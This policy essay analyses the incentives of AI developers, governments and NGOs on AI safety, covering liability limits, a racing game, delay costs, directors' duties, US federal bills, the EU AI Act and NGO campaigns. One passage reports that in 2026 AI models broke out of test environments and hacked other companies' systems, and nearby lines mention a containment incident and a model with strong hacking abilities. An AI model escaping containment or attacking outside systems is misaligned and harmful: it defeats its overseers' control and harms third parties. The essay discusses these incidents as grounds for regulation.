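It is less clear how many AI companies are in this position. Trout concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive a claim of $20 billion, which is about the most that any company can insure itself for, but that many start-ups probably could not. He names Anthropic as a possible exception because it was the start-up most likely to be able to raise more money. He put its value at about $60 billion in 2025. By June 2026 it was $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). A company worth that much could probably raise $20 billion, even if it doesn't have that much in cash.

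No company is rich enough to pay for larger disasters. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At only $1 million per death, the damages would come to $1 trillion, which is more than Anthropic is worth. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Trout (2024) adds that governments couldn't pay for such a disaster either, so no compensation scheme can make up for it afterwards.

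Even a rich company bears little of the harm it causes if injured people can't prove their case. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, harm from AI is often hard to trace to a particular design choice, partly because companies don't publish everything about how they manage risks. Responsibility may also be divided among the developer, the firm that built an application on its model, the firm that deployed it and the user. Courts are only beginning to deal with these questions. In November 2025, seven families sued AI developers, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026).

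Many companies reduce their liability further in their terms of service. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* describes how people often ask an AI for legal advice because they can't afford a lawyer, which means they also can't afford to hire one to sue if the advice is bad.

The effects of these obstacles multiply. If a developer's assets cover half of the harm and injured people can prove their case 40% of the time, the developer's share of the harm is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. In the example, safety spending falls to $69 million, less than a third of the amount that would be best for society.

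#### Insurance and government help

Insurance can make a company bear more of the cost of the harm it causes when it couldn't otherwise pay. The insurer charges a premium that reflects the risk, so the company pays for possible accidents in advance and can lower its premium by being more careful. But AI insurance is scarce. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from business policies. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million in cover, and specialist AI policies usually stop at $25 million to $50 million.

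Anthropic's insurance, too, may not cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. The company gives this warning in its filing for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, according to Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*.

Scarce insurance doesn't always make companies less careful, though. A wealthy, uninsured company has to pay for the harm it causes, as Anthropic did when it agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, so it has more reason to be careful than a company whose insurer would pay. A lack of insurance reduces the share of harm a company bears mainly when the company is small or when a disaster would bankrupt even a large one.

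Governments often pay for the harm that companies don't cover. They provide emergency services after a disaster, help the victims and sometimes rescue companies that the economy depends on. A developer that expects such help has less reason to avoid a disaster, and the government has more reason to demand prevention. Trout notes that government help seems to have been fairly limited after the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010, so a developer can't count on it.

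Some legal scholars want the law to make AI companies bear more of the harm from AI. Benjamin Gil Friedman's proposal, which he summarises on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025), would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them couldn't pay for. The purpose is to make each developer care about its rivals' mistakes and so give it a reason to monitor them, though careful companies might object to paying for those mistakes.

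### Why a company may want a rule and still race

Competition can make AI safer if customers notice the difference. Tsoy models a market in which one developer supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in chatbots to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Each agency therefore spends money on making its chatbot safer, and competition generally leads them to spend more than would maximize the industry's total profit.

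The developer in Tsoy's model doesn't pay for accidents directly. It gains something from safety because the agencies will pay more for a safer model, but it has to bargain over the price and doesn't get the full value of its safety work. It may therefore spend too little on safety, even though the agencies spend a lot. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, so his results give little evidence about whether competition makes those larger or smaller.

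Trout argues that competition increases the externalities of AI development. Customers can't easily see whether a developer has reduced the risk of a rare disaster, so safety work wins few sales, and the money could have gone into a more capable model. Safety research also has externalities, because rivals can copy a published method without paying for the work behind it.

Trout's evidence for this is weaker than his theory. He cites news reports of companies that rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. Neither shows how much the companies would have spent without rivals. He also works for AIUC, which could gain from the compulsory insurance he recommends, although he says it did not fund the research.

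A game with two companies shows how a race can continue even if both would like to stop it. Each company can slow down or race. The table gives one company's expected profit for each combination of choices, minus its expected losses from accidents. The numbers are invented, and the other company faces the same ones.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows down** | $6 billion | $1 billion |
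| **Company races** | $8 billion | $3 billion |

If the rival slows down, the company earns $8 billion by racing and $6 billion by slowing down. If the rival races, it earns $3 billion by racing and $1 billion by slowing down. Racing pays $2 billion more in both cases, so both companies race and earn $3 billion each. They would have earned $6 billion each if both had slowed down.

A rule can solve this problem. If racing carries a fine of more than $2 billion, slowing down becomes the better choice for each company, whatever the other does. Both then earn $6 billion and neither pays the fine. A company may therefore sincerely want a rule that limits it, and still race until there is one.

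The rule has to cover every serious competitor, because a company that slows down while an unregulated rival races is back in the $1 billion cell. Anthropic attached a similar condition in June 2026 when, according to Bloomberg, it suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce the agreement. The calls for a slowdown that the heads of AI companies made that September fit the same pattern.

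Anthropic's IPO filing also gives some support to the game's main assumption. In it, the company warns that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). But IPO filings list almost everything that might go wrong, so the warning doesn't show how large the effect would be.

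We can't tell from the game whether a particular company is sincere. A company that doesn't want a rule loses little by calling for one if it expects that lawmakers won't pass it. Actions that cost money are better evidence. *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026 and asked for mandatory checks on AI. In the game as described, no company would slow down alone, so the delay is evidence against the game. One possible explanation is that a short delay costs much less than assumed in the table.

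Racing alone may also be less attractive than it looks. Suppose a company that races while its rival slows down earns only $5 billion, because a serious accident would damage its own business too. It would then earn more by slowing down if its rival also slows down, and more by racing only if its rival races. The companies would no longer need a fine, but they would need a way to check that the other is keeping its promise. Whether voluntary agreements can work depends largely on which of the two games better describes the companies' situation, and nobody outside the companies knows their real profits and risks well enough to say.

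### What companies lose from accidents

Companies lose more from an accident than the damages a court makes them pay. The most important loss may be their future profits. In the example, a developer with a harm share of 0.1 has $1 billion to lose and spends nothing on safety. If an accident would also destroy future profits worth $3 billion, the developer has $4 billion to lose and does best by spending $139 million on safety. That is still less than the $230 million that would be best for society.

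This motive can also work in the opposite direction. Trout describes research by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who found that a company may be more careful than is best for society if accidents are the main threat to its survival. If the main threat is running out of money, it takes less care than its limited assets alone would predict. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in the second position, because they have large losses and their investors expect fast growth. The motive should get stronger as these companies become profitable.

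Accidents also damage the reputation of a whole industry. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the public and regulators turned against American nuclear power. Trout recounts that the owners of the other plants realised they were "hostages of each other" and set up an institute that inspects plants and puts pressure on careless operators. This self-regulation was unusually successful, though federal regulators could still take away a plant's licence.

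AI companies share a reputation in much the same way, but this gives each of them only part of the incentive it needs to be careful, because a careless company saves money while its rivals share the damage to that reputation. Worry about reputation can also lead to secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer, damaging information about both began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

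Employees can also punish a company by quitting. An Anthropic researcher quit in September 2026, warning that AI developers were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. Developers depend on a small number of highly skilled people, so losing them could be expensive. But one resignation doesn't show that such departures are common or that they change what a company does, and the staff who remain may be those who worry less.

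The strongest objection to the whole argument is that the owners and managers of an AI company can't pass the harm of human extinction on to other people, because they would die too. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Owners of AI companies have a strong reason to avoid extinction, since they and the people close to them would die, but society has a stronger one because it would lose everyone. Owners would also collect a much larger share of the profit than other people if things went well. An owner who expects a rival to build the same system anyway might also believe that stopping would barely reduce the danger. Owners can therefore fear extinction as other people do and still accept a larger risk than the public would.

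Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing pays little attention to the risks to everyone else. The risk section is long compared with Meta's, which had 15,600 words, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. But an IPO filing is meant to inform investors, so its focus on them is poor evidence of what the company cares about. It does show that people who don't own shares have no equivalent document.

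### The cost of delayed benefits

Safety measures often delay a product, and people who would have benefited from it lose out. Suppose a hospital AI system would save 1,000 lives a year, and six more months of testing would reduce the chance of an accident that kills 100,000 people. In those six months, 500 people would die because of the delay. If the testing lowers the chance of the accident from 1% to 0.4%, it saves 600 lives on average and is worth the wait. If it only lowers the chance to 0.6%, it saves 400 and the delay does more harm than good. These numbers are invented, but any real decision to delay a useful product involves a similar comparison.

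Deaths from AI accidents are more visible than deaths from delays in deploying AI systems. The families of accident victims know what happened and can sue or talk to journalists, but the families of patients who die during a delay usually never find out that the system could have saved them.

An NGO that campaigns for safer AI does not pay for the safety measures or the delay, so the same reasoning that predicts too little caution from companies predicts that NGOs will demand too much. In the model, an NGO that cared only about preventing harm would always demand more spending, because every extra dollar removes a little more risk. A more realistic NGO gives some weight to costs. If it counts each dollar of cost as 20 cents, it will ask for $391 million of safety spending in the example, compared with the $230 million that would be best for society.

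Which mistake is worse depends on how much the delay costs. The next table compares the total cost to society of four levels of safety spending. The last column assumes that every $1 million spent on safety also costs users $1 million in delayed benefits.

| Choice | Safety spending | Total cost without delay | Total cost with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a harm share of 0.2 | $69 million | $569 million | $639 million |
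| Best for society with delay | $161 million | $361 million | $522 million |
| Best for society without delay | $230 million | $330 million | $561 million |
| NGO that counts costs at 20% | $391 million | $411 million | $802 million |

The company's choice is much worse for society than the NGO's if there is no delay, but the NGO's is worse if there is one. In that case the company would also be closer to the best level of spending, but only by luck, since it ignores both the users' losses and most of the harm.

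Research on AI liability describes ways caution can go too far. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard increases spending on safety, but a very strict one could slow AI adoption or drive the developer out of the market. CSIS warns that many businesses will treat an activity they can't insure almost as if it were illegal. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict (no-fault) liability could reduce accidents but still hurt the people it is meant to protect, if their own injury insurance became more expensive than the extra safety was worth.

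None of this shows that NGOs ask for too much. To find out, researchers would have to estimate the harm a particular demand would prevent and the benefits it would delay, and for catastrophic risks both estimates are extremely uncertain. If a disaster could kill millions of people, even a small reduction in its probability could justify a long delay. Many NGO demands would also delay very little. For example, auditing hiring software for discrimination might take only weeks.

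Many of the people NGOs speak for also use AI and would gain from better products, so an NGO that ignored the benefits might lose their support. This risk restrains NGOs less than losing money restrains companies, because an NGO's supporters rarely see what they have missed because of a delay.

Public bodies have more to lose from both disasters and delays than companies or NGOs do. A government pays for much of the damage after a disaster, and it loses tax revenue and economic growth if useful products arrive late. In the model, its interests are therefore closest to those of society as a whole, provided that officials want what is best for the public.

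## To whom governments and companies answer

A government's interests may be close to society's, but the people who run it also want to keep their jobs, so their position on AI depends partly on who can vote them out, sue them or blame them. Company directors answer to a smaller group, mainly their shareholders, although the law gives them more freedom than people often assume.

### What directors owe their shareholders

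Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe two main duties to the company and its shareholders. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests before their own. Neither duty requires them to choose whatever earns the most this year. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts don't second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, with reasonable information and without a conflict of interest. If a board delays a model for six months of testing, it can argue that an accident would have cost the company more, and a court would almost certainly accept that.

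Directors are more likely to lose in court if they say openly that shareholders come second. In 2010, a Delaware court ruled against the directors of the classified advertising website Craigslist, who had defended a measure against a minority shareholder as protecting the site's culture of community service. The court held that directors of a for-profit company must promote its value for the benefit of its shareholders. The law therefore limits a board's stated reasons for caution more than the caution itself.

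Shareholders can influence a company more by electing the board and selling their shares than by suing. Even their votes have little effect at some companies, such as Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes.

Boards that ignore safety altogether also take a legal risk. In 2015, a listeria outbreak caused by Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court later let a shareholder sue the directors, because he had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. An AI company's board might face a similar lawsuit if it never discussed dangerous models. But any damages would go to the company, not to the people who got hurt.

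In a Delaware public benefit corporation, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. This lets a board give up profit for safety and say so. Only shareholders, not the public, can sue to enforce this balance. They must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the shares trade on a stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. At Anthropic's value in June 2026, 2% was worth about $19 billion.

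OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety and security. The attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted the company's restructuring in October 2025 on terms that require directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding those questions. The rule's effect depends largely on which decisions the board classifies as safety questions.

### The state's duty to protect

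The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, give states a wider duty than they give companies. States must protect people from human rights abuses by third parties, including companies, by taking steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress them. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means avoiding violations and dealing with any harm they are involved in. The principles also call on both states and companies to help give victims access to a remedy.

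Suppose hiring software rejects people because of their age. The state needs a law against age discrimination, an authority that enforces it and a court where applicants can claim compensation. Even in a country with weak laws, the developer and the employer should look for such problems in advance, correct what they find and help remedy any harm they caused.

This division of tasks explains part of the gap between governments and companies. A company can meet its responsibility through voluntary measures, but it's hard for a state to punish and redress abuses without binding rules. A state also has to protect everyone in its territory from every company, while a company is responsible only for harms that it causes, contributes to or is directly linked to through its business. No single developer causes national unemployment, for example, so each can regard it as the government's problem.

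The principles don't guarantee that a government will take a strong position. They are not a treaty, and no court enforces them directly. They also recommend a mix of mandatory and voluntary measures, so a government that relies mostly on companies' promises can still claim to follow them.

### Courts, voters and blame

Some courts do enforce a government's duty to protect people. In 1993, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people, about two years after experts had warned the authorities of the danger. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2004 that Turkey had violated the right to life because officials knew about the danger and did too little. A European government that ignored clear warnings about an AI system could face a similar claim, although the case would be harder to win if experts disagreed about the risk. American governments are under less legal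 pressure because the US Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Constitution generally doesn't require a state to protect people from private violence.

Officials also worry about blame, and they are blamed less for deaths from delay than for deaths from accidents, which are more visible. In one version of the earlier hospital example, six months of testing saves 400 lives on average, but 500 patients die because of the delay. An official who wanted to minimise deaths would skip the testing. But if the public blames the official for every accident death and only one in ten deaths from delay, the official would be blamed for 50 deaths by testing and an average of 400 more accident deaths by skipping it, and so will order the tests.

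If blame matters this much, we would expect politicians to ask for tougher rules soon after something goes wrong, and some American politicians did in 2026. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted new rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) wrote that Congress had failed on social media and must not fail again.

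The timing doesn't prove that lawmakers acted out of fear of blame. An incident also gives them new evidence about how dangerous AI is, and a lawmaker who cared only about the public would respond to that evidence too.

### Three questions that frame a risk

Organisations with different duties can see different problems in the same event. Schiff and colleagues use three questions to explain why the ethics documents of companies, NGOs and public bodies differ: what is the organisation responsible for, who should decide, and which values should come first? An organisation's answers form its "ethical frame", a set of assumptions about what the problem is and whose job it is to solve it.

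In 2026, AI models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. A developer can see this as a containment fault for its engineers to fix. Schiff and colleagues suggest that companies feel responsible mainly to shareholders and customers, but the victims of such a hack may be neither. Representative Sara Jacobs described the same events as a threat to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). NGOs often see themselves as watchdogs, and in a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other NGOs complained that companies had not been fully open about such incidents (ARI, 2026).

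The NGOs and companies differ even more on who should decide. The NGOs' letter asks Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory safety standards and to require independent audits. In an accord with the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX set dates for hiring outside auditors, for control standards and for board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies would choose and pay the auditors themselves.

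Schiff and colleagues suspect that companies emphasize trust and social responsibility partly as a signal to outsiders, since the companies' documents cover fewer topics and contain less about the law. They admit that motives are hard to determine, and they warn against examining only companies' motives, because governments want things from AI too.

### Growth, tax revenue and military power

Voters can punish a government for a weak economy as well as for a disaster. Early government AI strategies put growth first. Schiff and colleagues found that many aimed to raise a country's economic, political or even military standing against its rivals. International summits have also shifted their focus from safety towards investment, adoption and national control of AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

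A government that gets much of its tax revenue from a few large companies can be reluctant to upset them. In Ireland, ten corporate groups paid about half of all corporation tax in 2023. Many American technology firms have their European headquarters there, so the Irish regulator leads most EU data protection cases against them, and critics have often called it too lenient. The AI Act instead gives the European Commission sole power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, so no single country with tax revenue at stake makes those decisions.

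Governments also use AI, and strict rules would limit what they can do with it. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. *Lost in Translation* describes a civilian use that went wrong, the Robodebt scheme, in which the Australian government unlawfully used automated tools to claim back welfare payments, often from vulnerable people.

Rivalry with China puts the US government in a position like that of the two companies in the racing game. It might prefer that everyone slow down, but fears falling behind if it slows down alone. Mathias Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, writes that the 2025 AI Action Plan encourages American companies to release open models, partly to compete with Chinese ones, and to sell the whole range of American AI technology abroad. He also cites an estimate that the US has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity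 and China about 15%. With five times as much capacity, the US could probably slow down somewhat without falling behind. But more capacity doesn't guarantee better models, and a government that cares most about its lead may not want to test how much it can slow down.

Military and security motives can also strengthen a government's position. An enemy could use a model that can hack power stations, so a government worried about war has good reason to test it. These motives lead governments to focus on a narrow range of severe harms, though. The Action Plan recognises dangers to national security, but it also tells a federal standards agency to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk.

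### The White House, Congress and the states

A country can take several positions on AI at once because its institutions have different duties and answer to different people. The White House also changed its own position within about a year. Its 2025 Action Plan proposed withholding federal AI funding from states with "burdensome" AI rules. Risse notes that the plan did not define "burdensome".

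The change began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, officials had spent months dismissing worries about AI's national security risks, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). In June, an executive order asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*).

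The White House still preferred to avoid binding rules. In mid-September, President Trump remained opposed to regulation and dismissed the fears behind the companies' calls for a slowdown, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Two weeks later, the White House presented its accord with the industry. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026).

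In October, the president put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that also includes Vance and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that the White House sees AI risk largely as a national security matter. The task force gave developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

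It's hard to say how voluntary these arrangements are. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a law requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, developers treat the government's requests much like orders, and a score of 0 for bindingness would be too low. But an informal arrangement gives injured people no right to compensation, and a president can drop it at any time.

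By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues compare the bills.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
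| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Models must meet the government's safety standards |

The MONITOR Act most clearly puts the burden of proof on developers, because they can't release a model without approval. The SAFE AI Act is stronger in other respects. It would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, which is a long time given the pace of AI development.

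The three bills also leave stronger state laws in place, unlike earlier proposals. The draft Great American AI Act of June would have overridden for three years state laws on the development of AI models, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws, as Stan reported. The original FRONTIER Act, from July, aimed at uniform national standards. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, promised that it would keep the US "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He is not formally a sponsor of the revised version.

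Some members want to go much further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

A bill shows what its sponsors want, not what Congress wants. Sponsors can win attention with a strict bill they don't expect to pass, so they never have to answer for its costs. Outsiders also draft bills. Anthropic circulated a draft among lawmakers that Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges to be much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act.

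American states have fewer reasons than the federal government to worry about China, since they don't run the country's defence, but they do care about jobs and taxes. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required safety measures for the largest models and let the state sue developers over disasters. In his veto message, he pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A year later, while the federal government was still trying to stop states from regulating frontier AI, he signed a milder law that relies mainly on transparency.

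### Enforcement and delay in the European Union

The European Commission has stronger formal powers over frontier developers than any American agency. If a developer of general-purpose models breaks the AI Act, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

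These powers mostly apply after release. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't need permission to put a model on sale. The MONITOR Act would therefore be stricter than EU law on the burden of proof.

At the same time, the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, by at least a year. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of a plan to simplify digital rules and help European businesses compete. It also argued that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. That is reasonable, since a company can't easily follow a rule before its details are set, but job applicants will have to wait longer for protection.

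The EU relaxed only some of its rules. It kept to its timetable for general-purpose models and banned "nudification" apps. One explanation is that the rules for general-purpose models mostly affect a few large foreign companies, while the high-risk rules affect many European businesses that can invest elsewhere and that employ European voters. The difference could also be purely practical, because the rules for general-purpose models depend less on the missing standards.

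### Whether public bodies follow public concern

In *Lost in Translation*, Susan Aaronson and Michael Moreno examine three government consultations on AI between 2023 and 2024 and conclude that policymakers mostly didn't listen to the public's responses. This weakens the explanation that governments take stronger positions because they answer to the public.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
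|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Safe and responsible AI | Open AI models | National plan for ethical AI |
| Responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Responses per million people | About 19 | About 1 | About 1 |
| Time to respond | About nine weeks | About five weeks | About one week |

Governments are partly to blame for the small numbers. The American agency asked 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions, and there is little evidence that it looked for respondents outside the usual policy circles. Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed. The ministry told the researchers that it had included relevant contributions, but the plan had the same structure and content as the draft, with no changes marked.

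Australia did better. It also held roundtables and an online town hall, and its interim report matched public concerns with planned measures, including a temporary expert group to help design safeguards. Aaronson and Moreno still don't count Australia as responsive, because they think none of the three governments really changed its policy in light of the comments. That seems a little harsh, since setting up an expert group in answer to calls for specialised oversight is at least a partial response.

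The study measures how governments handle comments, not whether their policies match what most people want. The few people who responded were not a representative sample, so a government that followed them closely might have ignored everyone else. Aaronson and Moreno also note that officials tend to rely on academics and business leaders who develop or invest in AI. This can lead to regulatory capture, where regulation serves the industry instead of the public.

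Polls are a better guide to public opinion, although the wording matters a lot. *Lost in Translation* cites a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries, which found that people preferred AI companies to do the regulating, yet only 21% trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. In a 2025 Gallup survey of American adults, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% preferred faster development. Hashim and colleagues report that a late 2026 poll by the news site Transformer found that voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown.

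American policy in 2025 went against this majority. A government can do that if few people vote based on AI, and a poll that asks only about AI doesn't show how many do. By December 2026, some politicians in both parties were treating AI as an issue that could win votes. In articles for Transformer's series on the 2028 election, the Republican Nathaniel Moran advised his party to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast, while Trahan argued that Democrats couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver the protections voters were asking for.

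## How purpose, funding and staff shape what NGOs demand

NGOs have no voters to win over or shareholders to pay. They can't change an AI model or pass a law, so they press companies and governments to act by issuing public demands, collecting evidence of harm or going to court. NGOs in this watchdog role gain little by reporting that everything is fine, so they mostly publish problems.

### Demands, evidence and lawsuits

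In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account months earlier, and staff had banned it without telling the police. Under pressure from the Canadian government, the company promised to change when it reports users. In CIVICUS's *Without legal requirements, safeguards depend largely on each company’s policies* (2026), Caio Machado of The Future Society, an NGO that works on AI governance, identifies gaps that are arguments for a binding rule. Machado points out that OpenAI could change its threshold again and that no independent body can review its decisions. The company also reported over 200 referrals to law enforcement in one quarter, but Machado notes that it is hard to tell from this figure how many threats it missed or how many users it wrongly flagged.

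NGOs also defend existing rules. In Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, rights groups objected that the European Commission had proposed changes to the AI Act without an impact assessment, and that the changes would delay people's protection from high-risk systems. More than 133 organisations and experts had already urged the Commission not to reopen the law. The EU still postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

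A court has to respond to an NGO's lawsuit, even if a government has ignored the NGO's letters. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other NGOs sued to stop several companies from developing more advanced models.

### Why NGOs hold firm positions

Most NGOs settle on a purpose before they take a position on any particular bill. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American AI safety group founded in 2014, exists to support work on "safeguarding life", according to its *Financial Statements*. FLI's *Finances* explains that the board checks that policy positions fit this mission. FLI can decide that a bill is badly drafted, but it is unlikely to decide that catastrophic risk is outside its responsibility.

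Staffing probably has a similar effect. Suppose 1,000 people are qualified for a job at an AI safety group, and 100 of them are very worried about AI. If 20% of the very worried people and 1% of the others apply, the group gets 20 very worried applicants and 9 others. Very worried people are 10% of the qualified people but 69% of the applicants, so even an employer that picks at random will tend to hire mostly very worried people. These numbers are invented, and good data on why people join AI NGOs are hard to find. The staff aren't necessarily wrong, since some of them may worry more because they know more.

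Supporters reward alarming, simple messages, but not necessarily demands for strict rules. The campaign group Ekō wants a million signatures for its petition *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026). The petition compares AI with nuclear plants and smoke detectors, which people can shut down or test. The text that people sign asks governments and companies to protect human dignity and hold AI companies accountable, but it names no law, penalty or regulator. Almost anyone can agree with such a broad request, which helps the petition attract signatures but also lets companies claim to support it.

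Bargaining gives NGOs a reason to ask for more than they expect to get. If a lawmaker settles halfway between the two sides and companies ask for no safety testing, an NGO that wants six months of it should ask for twelve. Companies can exaggerate in the other direction, so the two sides' public positions may be further apart than the outcomes they would accept. Lawmakers stop listening to demands they find absurd, which limits how far an NGO can exaggerate.

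The consumer and digital rights group Public Knowledge has been unusually open about the compromises it would accept. Its *Hopes and Fears for President Trump's AI Action Plan* lists four priorities, including transparency rules, followed by narrower steps the group would welcome from an administration unlikely to adopt all four. The group would even accept a federal law that overrides state AI laws, as long as the federal standards were real and enforceable. Most campaigners have good reason to keep such concessions private until negotiations start.

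NGOs can also raise their demands when governments move towards their position. At the UN in September 2026, world leaders called for restraint in the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). FLI's director welcomed the calls but wanted practical solutions, given the urgency (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

Finally, an NGO doesn't have to carry out the policy it asks for. In September 2026, more than 60 organisations and experts called for a moratorium on frontier AI, which they defined as advanced or autonomous models with the potential to cause "severe or widespread harm". A government that agreed would have to decide which existing models this covers and what happens to the hospitals and businesses that use them. The signatories can leave those decisions to others, and they lose little if AI's benefits are delayed. This freedom also lets NGOs propose good ideas that officials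 might dismiss too early because they look difficult to administer.

Some NGOs work through the details, which can make their demands milder. After Tumbler Ridge, the simplest strong demand would have been a duty to report any user who discusses violence. Machado warns that such a duty could push companies to report ambiguous cases, such as someone writing fiction. He wants a clear legal threshold, human review and a remedy for people wrongly flagged.

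### What different NGOs ask for

The day before the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, more than 90 organisations launched a rival, the People's AI Action Plan. They included unions, consumer groups, privacy groups and environmental groups, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. Civic Tech Field Guide's *People's AI Action Plan* later put the number of organisations at more than 130. In the launch text, the organisations demand that AI serve the public before company profits, and that workers, parents and other affected people decide how to use it and whether to use some kinds at all.

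The coalition left concrete policies to its members, whose concerns vary a lot. The president of National Nurses United, a union, supported AI that helps nurses care for patients but opposed testing unproven systems on them. A community group from Memphis objected to environmental damage from data centres. The launch text doesn't mention loss of control or extinction.

Labour groups tend to want a say in how employers use AI, which is a milder demand than a halt to its development. The AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, describes its "Workers First Initiative on AI" as a blueprint for employers to work with employees and unions so that workers benefit from the technology.

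The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, is much narrower. Its only demand is a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports it. An early count on the statement's website showed 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them collected by Ekō.

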